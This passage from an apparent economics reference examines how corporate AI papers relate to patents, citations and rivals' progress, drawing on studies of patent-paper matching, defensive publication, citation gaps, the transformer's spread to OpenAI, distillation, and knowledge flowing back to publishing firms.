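Finding the paper that matches a given patent was harder. Rose and colleagues took 327,666 known patent-paper pairs and used Pat-SPECTER to search a huge database for the 1,000 papers from the right years that were most similar to each patent. The correct paper was among them for 251,407 pairs, or about 77%, and for 90% of the pairs that were most certain to be real. But only about half of all the correct papers were in the top 100. The model can narrow millions of papers to a shortlist, but an economist still needs names to choose from it, and Rose and colleagues recommend filtering by name before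 comparing the texts.

Matching papers to patents also fails when the data are incomplete. In the database the researchers used, 45.5% of the works had no English abstract, so the model couldn't compare them. An economist who misses a paper-patent pair will count the invention as unpublished, which makes published and unpublished inventions look more alike than they are. Matching is also harder in AI because a single technical report on a large model may describe dozens of inventions.

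### Whether papers bring inventions to more people

A firm that patents an invention without publishing a paper about it may leave many potential users unaware of it. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 AI-related articles in a mostly biomedical archive and found that only 746 (0.4%) cited a patent. Their search detected only references labeled as patents, so the true share is probably higher. Industrial researchers also seem to prefer papers to patents. In a survey cited by Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024) in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, more of them ranked publications than patents as an important source of information about their rivals' research.

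*Science and Technology Co-evolution in AI* (Motohashi, 2020) looked for the effect in patent citations. The study matched papers to patents by researcher rather than by invention, finding people in the United States whose names and employers appeared on both. More than 25% of AI patents had at least one inventor who had worked both at a company and at a university or public laboratory, compared with under 10% of patents in general.

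Motohashi then compared 51,946 patents by people who had published at least one AI paper with 75,252 by people who had patented in AI but not published. The data, collected in 2016, cover patents from after 2000 and predate large language models. After adjusting for year and technical field, patents by the published researchers received about 0.85 more citations each, or about 1.0 more when counting only citations from other applicants.

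The second number is larger than the first because the owners of these patents cited them slightly less in their own later patents, by about 0.15 citations per patent. In a second comparison, with patents from narrower technical categories, both increases were about 1.46. All the extra use Motohashi found therefore came from outsiders, as one would expect if papers mainly help other people find an invention.

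However, the study counts a patent even if its inventor's papers were about something else, and people who publish may be better inventors. Motohashi tried to allow for this by looking only at researchers who had published. The patents they applied for after an AI paper received about 0.36 more outside citations than those they applied for before one. That makes talent a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because researchers gain experience and may work on more important projects later in their careers.

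Xirong Shen's 2021 working paper, *Winning Long and Far*, used AI patents and papers to study whether a firm gains from publishing, which outside citations can't show. Valentine and colleagues cite it as evidence of reciprocity, meaning that publishing firms benefit from the inventions that follow.

### What firms do when a patent gets weaker

If a patent makes it safer to publish, a firm should respond when its patent weakens. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) tested this in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?* They used cases in which a firm got a patent before a similar application, filed earlier by someone else, became public. The examiner couldn't have known about the secret application, but it counts as prior art, so a court will probably read the firm's patent more narrowly.

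Arora and colleagues compared each affected patent-paper pair with another pair from the same firm, whose paper came out in the same year on the same subject. In both cases a rival's similar patent became public, so the firm learned that a competitor was working on something similar. But in the comparison pairs the rival had applied later, so its patent did not weaken the firm's.

The firm's own later papers cited the affected paper 19% less than they otherwise would have. The drop was 35% in the life sciences and 21% in computing and engineering, with no clear change in the physical sciences. The firm's later patents cited the paper over 40% less, but such citations were already so rare that the exact size of the drop means little. Citations from outside the firm didn't change significantly.

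The 19% drop fits a simple model. Suppose the firm does an amount *r* of further research on its discovery, which adds *vr* to the discovery's value and costs ½*cr*². If the firm can keep a share Φ of the value, its profit is

Φ*vr* − ½*cr*².

Profit is highest when *r* = Φ*v*/*c*, so the firm's research, *r*, is proportional to the share it keeps, Φ. If a weaker patent reduces that share from 50% to 40%, the firm will do a fifth less research.

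A firm can also make money from an invention by selling the patent to a company better placed to use it. Citations from the firm's own papers dropped by 37% where firms seldom trade patents, but didn't drop significantly where they trade more often. Arora and colleagues conclude that a patent matters most to a firm that can't easily bring the invention to market itself or sell it to someone who can. The largest AI companies have plenty of computing power and customers, so they may depend less on patents than a startup does.

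Fewer citations could also mean that firms published less, not that they did less research, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. They think the fall in patents makes a real cut in research more likely, but a firm that had decided to keep its later work secret would also file fewer patents. The sample covers only 81 American firms from 1990 to 2015, and a single firm supplied nearly half of the papers. In a larger sample of 766 firms, which didn't require patents to have a matching paper, the firms' later patents cited the weakened patents less, but the drop was well under 10%.

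Outside citations matter as much as internal ones to a firm deciding whether to publish. Outsiders cited these papers at least seven times as often as the firm did. When the patent weakened, the firm did less with its own discovery, but outsiders kept citing the papers as much as before. There is also some evidence that firms benefit more from outsiders' work that builds on a paper when they hold a patent on the same invention.

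### Publishing so that nobody can patent

Defensive publication makes most sense for a firm that doesn't expect to get the patent itself. An ordinary journal will do, but some firms pay to publish in *Research Disclosure*, a periodical that exists largely for this purpose. Its publisher sends it to patent offices around the world, and since 2001 it has been on the list of sources they must check under the international patent treaty. Firms have been able to publish in it anonymously since 1968, which keeps competitors from learning who is working on the technology. An anonymous notice does nothing for a firm's reputation or recruitment, so a firm that pays for one must care about stopping others from patenting the invention.

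Ganglmair and Kann (2025), in *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, studied about 50,600 defensive publications from 1962 to 2022. The largest group was in physics, a category that includes computing. They also cite interviews with 56 German industrial firms. Seven in ten of those firms used defensive publication, for up to a third of their inventions.

Ganglmair and Kann found that many of the disclosures firms published in this way seemed to be ahead of the patents, not just leftovers. They used a language model to find the patents most similar to each disclosure and checked which came first. In physics in the early 1990s, over 60% of disclosures appeared before anyone had applied for any of the three most similar patents. By the early 2000s, the share had fallen to about 40%, and about 10% of disclosures came before all ten of the most similar patents.

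Those later figures are less impressive when compared with chance. If the order were random, a disclosure would precede all three of its closest patents 25% of the time and all ten of its closest 9% of the time. The figures for the early 1990s are well above these rates, but the number of patents grew quickly afterwards, so a disclosure from that time had more later patents to resemble.

Ganglmair and Kann also estimated what the disclosures were worth by checking how many of the 100 most similar patents were among the most cited 10% in their field. In physics and electricity, the share rose above the expected 10% in the early 2000s. They conclude that firms sometimes give away valuable inventions. But some disclosures may be minor variations on an invention the firm had patented, and these would resemble a valuable patent without being worth much.

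The 2011 American patent reform made defensive publication easier. Under the old rules, the patent went to whoever could prove they had made the invention first, for example with a laboratory notebook. For applications filed since March 16, 2013, it goes to the first inventor to apply. Suppose a rival makes an invention on January 1, a firm publishes the same invention on March 1, and the rival applies for a patent on April 10. The paper can now block the patent because it came out before the application, whereas under the old rules the rival could have used its notebook to show that it had the invention before the paper came out.

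The reform also hurt firms that were slow to apply. The published version of *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that firms responded by publishing more in the technologies where they lagged. It counted a firm as lagging in a technology if the share of the firm's patents in that technology was in the bottom quarter among its competitors. By this measure, IBM lagged in aircraft, which made up 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's. After the reform, patent offices also rejected more applications from the lagging firms' competitors for being obvious or not new.

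The increase in publishing was small, probably no more than a few percent, and it came mostly from firms that were short of money. The higher rejection rate is consistent with defensive publishing, but the comparison doesn't link the rejections to particular papers. Firms didn't become more open in general. *The Impact of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act on Firms’ R&D Disclosure* (2020) found that after the reform, innovative firms reduced what they wrote about their research in company reports by more than other firms did.

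An AI lab can stop rivals from patenting its method by posting a preprint, which is free and has a public date. Rivals can still use the method, though, so if the lab doesn't expect anyone to try to patent it, it has shared the method and gained nothing in return.

### Whether firms publish their better inventions

Any comparison between published and unpublished inventions can be misleading if firms choose which ones to publish based on quality. Suppose a firm has 100 good patents that will each receive ten citations and 100 ordinary ones that will each receive four. It publishes papers on 60 of the good inventions and 20 of the ordinary ones, and the papers have no effect on citations. The patents with papers will average 8.5 citations and the others 6. An economist who didn't know how the firm had chosen might conclude that publishing added 2.5 citations per patent.

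The comparison could also understate the benefit of publishing if firms publish mainly their weaker inventions. Valentine and colleagues found that firms published more in the technologies where they were weakest, and AI labs now seem to hold back the work that gives them the greatest advantage. Companies were more open about AI in the years Motohashi studied, so that study is more likely to overstate the effect of publishing, but a similar study of today's leading labs might understate it.

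Economists can reduce the problem by comparing patents from the same technical field and year, as Motohashi did, but those patents can still differ greatly in quality. Arora and colleagues have a better comparison, since their pairs come from the same firm and the stock market valued the two groups of patents about equally when they were granted. But every invention in their main sample had both a patent and a paper, and they didn't use the larger sample to compare published inventions with unpublished ones. The study can therefore measure the effect of a weaker patent but not the effect of publishing.

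It would help to compare outside citations to a patent before and after the matching paper appears, but this is rarely possible because the paper often comes out while the application is still secret and nobody else can cite it. Economists need something that makes firms publish for reasons unrelated to the quality of their inventions. The 2011 reform partly did this, so economists could check whether the inventions that firms published because of it led to more outside patents than similar ones they kept to themselves. But those inventions came from fields where the firms were weak, so the answer might not apply to an AI lab's best work.

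## Who builds on corporate AI papers

Those who build on a company's AI papers include academics, inventors in other industries, start-ups and rival labs. Academics are the easiest to track because they cite what they use.

### How often academics cite company papers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared machine learning papers from leading American companies and universities. Nearly all the companies published far fewer papers than the universities, but their papers received significantly more citations. Even so, papers written only by university researchers have made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most cited since 2010. The companies' leading papers were more often written with university researchers than by company researchers alone.

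Färber and Tampakis (2023) measured the gap in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*. They sorted about 77,000 AI journal and conference papers published from 2012 to 2021 by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both. They did the same for papers from five major AI conferences and for papers in electrical engineering.

| Citations per paper | University only | Joint | Company only |
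|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, average | 17 | 70 | 84 |
| Five AI conferences, average | 24 | 38 | 80 |
| Five AI conferences, median | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Electrical engineering, average | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The average company paper in AI received almost five times as many citations as the average university paper. There is no such gap in electrical engineering, so the gap isn't a general feature of corporate research.

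A few highly cited papers account for much of the difference. Google wrote about one in seven of the company-only papers and received more than half of the citations to them. Its 2018 paper on BERT, a language model, had over 15,000 citations, which adds about 10 to the company average. A University of Toronto paper had almost 20,000, but it adds less than 0.3 to the university average because there were 72,000 university papers. Without Google, the company average falls to 41, and without the top three companies it falls to 24. At the big conferences, the median company paper had no more citations than the median university paper.

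### Why company papers attract more citations

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) found a similar gap at top AI conferences. Papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in their first five years, compared with 38 for the rest. But companies hire prominent researchers, whose papers would probably be cited often wherever they worked.

To allow for this, Yue looked at 3,965 researchers who listed both a company and a university on the same paper, and compared the papers each wrote in the same year with different teams. One of them, Joelle Pineau, divided her time between McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she wrote about reinforcement learning with colleagues from industry, and about a smart wheelchair and cancer treatment in mice with colleagues from universities.

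Among these researchers' papers, the gap was 71% instead of 202%. Papers without company involvement averaged 24 citations, and those with it averaged 17 more. Yue then controlled for the author, the year, the university and the co-authors' experience. Papers written entirely by company researchers still had 12% to 44% more citations than those written entirely by academics, depending on the statistical method. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from which researchers the companies hire.

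Yue argues that the rest comes mainly from the companies' resources, such as computing power and private data. The advantage was larger at companies that published more and was concentrated among the most successful papers. Company involvement raised a paper's chance of reaching the top 5% by about 54%.

His main example is a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea almost ten years earlier. Hinton's team used Google's speech and image data to show that it worked for large neural networks. The paper had over 14,000 citations by May 2023.

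Resources may not explain the whole remainder. A company that publishes a lot is well known, and some people may cite a Google paper because it comes from Google. Researchers who work in both places may also take their most promising ideas to the company, or the company may stop them from publishing dull results. For these reasons, Yue calls the 12–44% a correlation.

Some of the gap probably also reflects topic. When the same researchers worked with companies, they wrote more about computer science, engineering and language and less about medicine, biochemistry and physics. Yue's main measure adjusts for broad field, but a paper on a fashionable kind of neural network will still attract more citations than one on an unfashionable kind. He doesn't estimate how much of the remaining gap comes from topic.

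Collaboration between companies and academics seems to help ordinary papers more than the most cited ones. In Färber and Tampakis's sample of conference papers, the median joint paper had eight citations, compared with five for papers by companies or academics alone, while company-only papers had by far the highest mean. A joint paper can draw on the company's computers and the academics' expertise, and colleagues of both groups may cite it. But companies also tend to choose strong academics as partners, so the gap between medians exaggerates the benefit of collaboration.

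All of this citation data predates ChatGPT. If labs now hold back more of the methods that competitors want, their recent papers may receive fewer citations than Google's did in the 2010s.

### Whether companies steer academic research

Academics who cite a company's paper may have planned to work on the topic anyway. Färber and Tampakis describe two studies that compare company and academic research. Hagendorff and Meding studied papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found that academic papers mentioned popular topics, such as reinforcement learning, about two years later than company papers did. Klinger and colleagues studied around 90,000 preprints and found that company research was more influential and less diverse than academic research.

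Neither finding shows that academics were following the companies. Deep learning came from universities, and companies then hired many of the people who developed it. Companies could have been first to write about a topic simply because they moved faster or had more computers.

Yue has better evidence, because he shows the same researcher choosing different topics with different colleagues. But his evidence is about people who work with a company. For people who only read its papers, the best evidence is Shvadron's finding that papers citing corporate research are closer to that research than their authors' earlier work was.

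Even if companies steer some academics, they haven't steered all of them. Companies were involved in about 7% of the AI keywords that Färber and Tampakis matched to a subfield, and in more than twice that share for computer vision. But academics continued to study the theoretical foundations of AI and systems of many cooperating programs with almost no company involvement.

### Inventors in other industries

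A 2021 American patent describes a device that shows surgeons a magnified view of the body part they are operating on. It builds on two earlier facial recognition patents. *AI-Absorbing Innovation* (Morse and Nain, 2026) uses this patent as an example of AI spreading to inventors outside information technology.

They examined 6.7 million American patents from outside that industry, granted between 1979 and 2024, and found that about 300,000 cite at least one AI patent. In the last two years of the data, about 10% of such patents granted to American firms cited one. Citing an AI patent was associated with a 0.4% higher stock-market value for the new patent, but only outside information technology. This fits the idea that much of AI's value comes from combining it with knowledge of another field, such as surgery.

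The 10% is a rough guide to how far AI has spread. Morse and Nain identify AI patents by their official classification, and one of the classes they include covers digital computers in general. They also follow citations from patents to other patents, so an invention that uses a method from a company's paper appears in their data only if its patent also cites an AI patent. Shen's working paper does include research papers in its analysis, and it suggests that the publishing firm can benefit from later inventions that build on them.

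### How AI knowledge moves within and between the United States and China

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, also follow patents that cite patents. They found that only about 40% of the patents labelled as AI in the American patent office's dataset are about AI, so they trained a language model to identify AI patents. The model was right 97% of the time, and they applied it to American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023.

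In 2023 China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197, though AI made up about a fifth of all patents in both countries. A few large companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Google, hold many of the American patents. In China, universities and state-owned companies have a much bigger role, alongside private companies such as Tencent and Baidu.

Fang and colleagues measured how strongly each group tends to cite patents from its own group and from others, with each group's scores adding up to 1. American universities and research institutes scored about 0.90 for citing their own group, so they rarely built on company patents. American companies scored 0.475 for citing those institutions. Chinese research institutions scored 0.40 for citing companies, and China's private companies scored slightly higher for citing state-owned companies and research institutions (0.533) than for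 citing one another (0.467).

American academics cite company papers heavily and write many papers with company researchers. None of this shows up when a university patent cites only other university patents. Fang and colleagues' comparison of American universities to an ivory tower therefore probably describes the universities' patents better than it describes how their academics learn.

To compare the two countries, Fang and colleagues had to allow for the rapid growth in Chinese patents, which gives inventors more Chinese work to cite. They calculated

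(citations to American patents ÷ number of American patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents).

Suppose Chinese inventors cite a pool of one million American patents 300 times and a pool of two million Chinese patents 400 times. That is 0.0003 citations per American patent and 0.0002 per Chinese patent, a ratio of 1.5, so they are 50% more likely to cite a given American patent than a given Chinese one.

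On this measure, China and the United States have come to rely more on each other's patents since about 2005, despite their political rivalry. But in AI, China depends more on the United States than the United States does on China. Chinese AI patents cite American work more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively than other American patents do. The data end in 2023, before Chinese open models became popular in the United States.

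*The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to connect papers with AI patents inside China. Across 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020, a region patented more when the regions its researchers wrote AI papers with were patenting more. This held almost only where private companies dominated research and development, and regions dominated by state-owned or foreign companies gained practically nothing. The papers came from all kinds of institutions, so the result isn't specific to corporate research, but it fits the idea that a firm needs absorptive capacity to profit from what others publish.

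### Start-ups

Start-ups' use of corporate papers is harder to trace than that of academics or large companies, since many start-ups neither publish nor patent. Hugging Face, an unusually visible case, began in 2016 by making a chatbot for teenagers. In late 2018, within weeks of Google publishing BERT and its code, Hugging Face released a version for PyTorch, a programming tool that many researchers preferred to Google's own. That version grew into a widely used library of AI models, and in 2023 investors, including Google, valued the company at $4.5 billion.

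Hugging Face didn't have to pay for the research behind BERT, and Google's work reached a much larger audience. Hugging Face's use of BERT also posed little competitive threat to Google, because Hugging Face helped people use models and didn't run a search engine.

Former staff of the publishing firm founded other start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who helped write the transformer paper as a Google intern, later co-founded Cohere. Such founders know things that aren't in the paper, so their companies' success can't show what a reader could have done with the paper alone.

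### How the transformer reached OpenAI

The evidence that firms lose value when rivals use their research comes from averages across thousands of manufacturers. The best-known single case in AI is the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, described in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017.

Most of the best translation programs at the time read a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. Researchers in Montreal had already published a technique called attention, which let such a program look back at the most relevant words. Google's team built a network that relied on attention and no longer had to read in order, so chips could process all the words of a sentence at once. In the paper's notation, the central step is

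softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with every word's key to score how relevant each of those words is to the first. Dividing the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key, keeps them from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to 1. The network then averages the values using these weights.

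"Attention Is All You Need" described the Transformer in enough detail for a competent engineer to build one, and Google also released code. The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so a rival could try the design without a huge data centre.

Google had filed a first patent application about three weeks before it posted the paper, which is the recommended order. The patent was granted in 2019, and its main claim covers a network with two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Another Google team dropped the encoder for some tasks, described the result in a January 2018 paper and applied for a patent on that too.

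OpenAI used this decoder-only design for its first GPT model, released in June 2018, and cited both Google papers. It trained the model to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Ilya Sutskever later said OpenAI had seen the transformer's importance the day after the paper came out. OpenAI built much larger versions and released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after Google's paper. Google isn't known to have used its patents against OpenAI.

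"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, and most of the others started companies. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped develop, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back.

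### What Google gained from it

Google has used transformers in its search engine, translation service and Gemini models. It could have done this without publishing, so these uses show the value of the research, not of the paper.

BERT is a better example of a gain from publishing. Google released it four months after OpenAI's first GPT and used the same broad approach of training a model on a lot of text, then adapting it to particular tasks. Google changed the method so the model could use the words on both sides of a gap, and made one version the same size as OpenAI's model to compare them. In 2019 Google said BERT was helping with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google was extending work that OpenAI had based on Google's own idea, though Google might have arrived at something like BERT by itself.

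Google also sells computing to other companies that train transformers. In October 2025 Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The spread of the transformer created some of that business, along with much of the competition that Google's Gemini faces.

### What secrecy would have achieved

Google published the transformer, the technology behind ChatGPT. Whether it should have kept the transformer secret depends on how long the secret would have lasted. Attention was already public, and other groups were looking for faster alternatives to reading word by word. Facebook had published one a month before Google's paper. Another lab might have found the transformer within a year, or it might have taken five.

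If Google had stopped its staff from publishing, they would still have carried the idea with them when they left, and some might have left sooner. Without OpenAI's work to respond to, Google might have developed BERT later or not at all.

Google had the transformer for as long as OpenAI did, along with far more money and computing power, but it chose not to release its chatbot. A longer lead would have helped Google only if it had used the extra time to release a product.

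The transformer is also famous because it succeeded. Google published many other papers in 2017, most of which gave rivals little, and its managers had to choose a publication policy before they knew which paper would matter. Even experts can miss an important result, as when a conference rejected the distillation paper that Hinton's team had written for it.

Other labs may independently find ideas that a company keeps secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It didn't explain the training method in detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on many tests, and published its method. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas.

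OpenAI released its first GPT a year after Google published its transformer paper, while DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's o1, whose method OpenAI hadn't published. By 2024 many more labs were capable of this work, and o1 had shown them what was possible, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy speeds up rivals. It does suggest that the strength of the competition can matter more than whether a lab publishes.

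### Other ways methods reach rivals

A lab that stops publishing closes only one of several routes to its competitors.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it may still lack | How a lab can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The method and evidence that it works | Data and unreported details | Delay or withhold them |
| Hiring | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Code and data that staff can't lawfully take | Pay more or use contracts |
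| Open weights | A working model to adapt | The training data and full method | Keep the weights private |
| A competitor's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | The method that produced them | Block suspicious accounts and hide reasoning |

Experienced researchers who join or start a competitor can bring it more knowledge than a paper would, because they know which experiments aren't worth repeating. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, included Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had all worked on GPT-3. But more labs can learn from a paper than from a researcher, who can work for only one at a time.

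In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI used the design of Meta's Llama models for its own Yi models, but trained them from scratch. Other rivals adapt open weights directly, which saves them the cost of training a model from scratch.

Training on a competitor's outputs uses distillation, the technique that Hinton's team popularised. In 2023 Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of how to follow instructions, then trained one of Meta's small Llama models on them. The project cost less than $600. In a small test, the trained model behaved much like OpenAI's, though it was less capable in general.

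DeepSeek compared two ways of training a mid-sized Qwen model. The model scored 47% on a difficult mathematics competition when trained by trial and error. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after distillation, which meant training it on examples from DeepSeek's own R1 model. A rival with enough of R1's answers could do the same. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using OpenAI's outputs in this way, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

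A lab that keeps a method secret can still give rivals some of the method's benefit by selling access to the model. A rival gets a model that can do some of the same things but may not learn how to build a better one.

### What a withheld method is worth

Labs seem to think their unpublished methods are valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it had redacted parts of the report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

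Better methods seem to account for much of the recent progress. On December 4, 2026, McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, less than outsiders generally assumed, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. ITHome's Chinese-language *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) adds that he accepted a competitive disadvantage by revealing this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

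*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can match a year-old model with about a sixth of the computing power. It also finds that the top ten models are within 0.2 points of each other, while the best models gain 0.55 points a year, which puts the leading labs only about four months apart.

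These two estimates give a rough value for secrecy. A lab whose methods are four months ahead is 6 to the power ⅓, or about 1.8, times as efficient as a rival, so a training run that costs the lab $100 million would cost the rival about $180 million. That difference reflects everything the lab discovered in four months. If a year's progress consists of 20 equally useful methods, a rival that lacks only one of them would need about 9% more computing power, raising its cost to $109 million. Keeping a typical method secret would then be worth much less than the sixfold figure suggests, though a method like the transformer could be worth far more.

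In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and separated the effects of computing power, progress shared by all developers, and methods specific to one company. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient over the period, so many useful methods reached the whole industry in one way or another.

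Private methods mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft, the most efficient company, was 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Some of that advantage may have come from other labs. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written, and Mertens and colleagues count using such "teacher" models as part of a company's secret sauce.

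The disagreement with Anthropic may come partly from the data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much computing power most of their models used, so outsiders have to estimate it. If those estimates are too high, as McCandlish says they are for Claude, a study like this will attribute too much to computing power and too little to the company's methods. The study also ends in March 2025, before most of the models Anthropic was describing.

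What a company gives away by publishing also depends on the kind of method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds at the leading labs, a company can publish a new model design and still keep secret its more valuable knowledge of how to choose and clean data. But the models tested were tiny by commercial standards, and some methods work much better on large models.

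Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An academic or start-up using it would save little, while a rival with a huge data centre could cut its training costs by three quarters. A lab that publishes such a method gives the most help to its strongest competitors and can expect fewer improvements from academics, who can't afford to test the method at the size where it works best.

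## Whether outside work on a firm's papers leads to more patents for the firm

A firm's published research can help its rivals, but it can also help the firm if outsiders extend the work and the firm uses their results in new inventions. Economists look for this return of knowledge, or spill-in, by checking whether a firm's patents cite outside research that builds on the firm's own papers. It is harder to tell whether the outside research causes the patents, and whether the firm benefits from it as much as its rivals do.

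### What comes back to the firm

Shvadron traced several examples through citations. In the clearest one, researchers at Universal Display Corporation, which develops organic light-emitting diodes for screens, published papers between 2000 and 2002 on making these devices more efficient and longer-lasting. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built on that work and found in 2005 that silver could replace the usual material in one of the electrodes. Two years later, Universal Display applied for a patent that discusses the Hong Kong paper and uses a thin layer of silver or a similar metal to improve the colours.

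An example from Adobe is closer to AI. In a 2008 paper, Adobe described tools that would let people label and edit moving objects in a video. The tools needed software that could separate each object from its background, which existing methods did badly. Researchers at Oregon State University cited Adobe's paper as a reason to develop a better method, and a team from Georgia Tech and Google then improved on that method. In 2013 Adobe applied for a patent on a way to pick out an object when the user types a word such as "dog". In the patent, Adobe compares its technique with four outside methods and reports that its own was more accurate in most cases.

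Universal Display used the outside research in its invention, while Adobe used it as a benchmark. Both uses produce the same kind of patent citation, so counting citations can't distinguish them.

Outside work on a firm's research sometimes leads to no patents for the firm. In 2004 researchers at Bell Labs, then part of Lucent, found a way to use electricity to control how liquids behave on very finely textured surfaces. More than 2,400 patents cite the outside research that followed, but none belongs to Bell Labs or Lucent. Shvadron suggests that the company wanted the discovery for batteries, while many outsiders developed it for "lab-on-a-chip" devices, which test tiny amounts of liquid and were not among Lucent's products.

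### How often a firm's patents lead back to its papers

Shvadron measured how common these connections are by tracing 224,881 papers published by publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2000. The firms' own patents cited only 7% of them. For another 33%, one of the firm's patents cited outside research that built on the paper, either directly or through a chain of up to three papers. The table shows the shortest route for each paper, with the average time from the paper to the patent application. The times come from a larger set of papers that extends to 2015.

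| Route from the firm's paper to its patent | Share of papers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The patent cites the paper | 7.0% | 3.5 years |
| Through one outside paper | 7.3% | 8.2 years |
| Through two | 12.3% | 11.2 years |
| Through three | 13.6% | 13.4 years |
| No connection found | 59.8% | – |

Most of the 33% comes from the longer chains, which are weak evidence that anything useful came back. In Shvadron's main sample, the average company paper has almost 13,000 outside papers within three steps of it, and the median paper has about 2,100. A large company that cites a lot of research will cite some of those papers by chance. IBM has 563 patents that cite follow-on research to its superconductor discovery, but that number is less impressive given that the follow-on research includes about 450,000 papers.

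Tracing the same number of steps from similar papers by other organisations could show how much is chance. Shvadron made this comparison only for direct citations. He matched each company paper with a random paper by others from the same journal and year. The firms' patents cited 5.6% of their own papers and 0.4% of the matched ones, so firms clearly draw more on their own research. But that doesn't show how many of the longer chains are more than chance.

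In some cases the firm probably hired the outside researcher or worked with them. About one in nine of the patents that cite follow-on research has an inventor who shares a name with someone who wrote one of the cited outside papers, though some of these matches will be coincidences.

### What happens with AI papers

The main study of spill-in from AI research is *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, by Jee and Sohn (2023). They collected 56,981 papers published from 2006 to 2016 at ten leading conferences and in ten journals. They chose 86 listed companies that had sponsored at least one of the conferences and published in the field. Researchers at these companies wrote or co-wrote 5,835 of the papers, with Microsoft, Google and IBM contributing the most.

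Each company paper's spillover pool consists of the later papers in the collection that cite it. Jee and Sohn searched worldwide patent applications up to 2017 for citations to any paper in a pool, and recorded whether the applicant was the firm that published the original paper or someone else. The voice assistant patent in the invented example at the start of this reference would count for Firm A, because it cites a university paper that cites Firm A's.

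They analysed the data with a Cox regression, a method that medical researchers often use to study what makes patients fall ill sooner or later. Here the event is a patent application instead of an illness:

λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β*z*ᵢ + γ*x*ᵢ(*t*)).

The left side is the rate at which applications citing paper *i*'s pool arrive at time *t*. The term λ₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, which can vary in any way. The paper's fixed features, such as its number of authors, go into *z*ᵢ, and features that change, such as the size of its pool, go into *x*ᵢ(*t*). The regression estimates β and γ, which show how strongly each feature is associated with the rate. Because of the exponential, every additional paper in the pool multiplies the rate by the same factor. Jee and Sohn measured each pool a year before the application, so that papers written afterwards couldn't help explain the application.

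They measured the pool's size, how similar its topics were to the original paper's, and the share of its papers with a company author. Similarity and the company share both run from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the pool | Estimate for the publishing firm | Estimate for outsiders | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional paper | 0.0228 | 0.0068 | Yes |
| Similarity to the original | 2.28 | 1.08 | Yes |
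| Share of company papers | 0.24 | 0.18 | No |

With ten more papers in the pool, the firm's patenting rate is about 26% higher (exp(10 × 0.0228) ≈ 1.26) and the outsiders' rate is about 7% higher. If similarity rises by 0.1, the firm's rate rises by 26% and the outsiders' rate by 11%.

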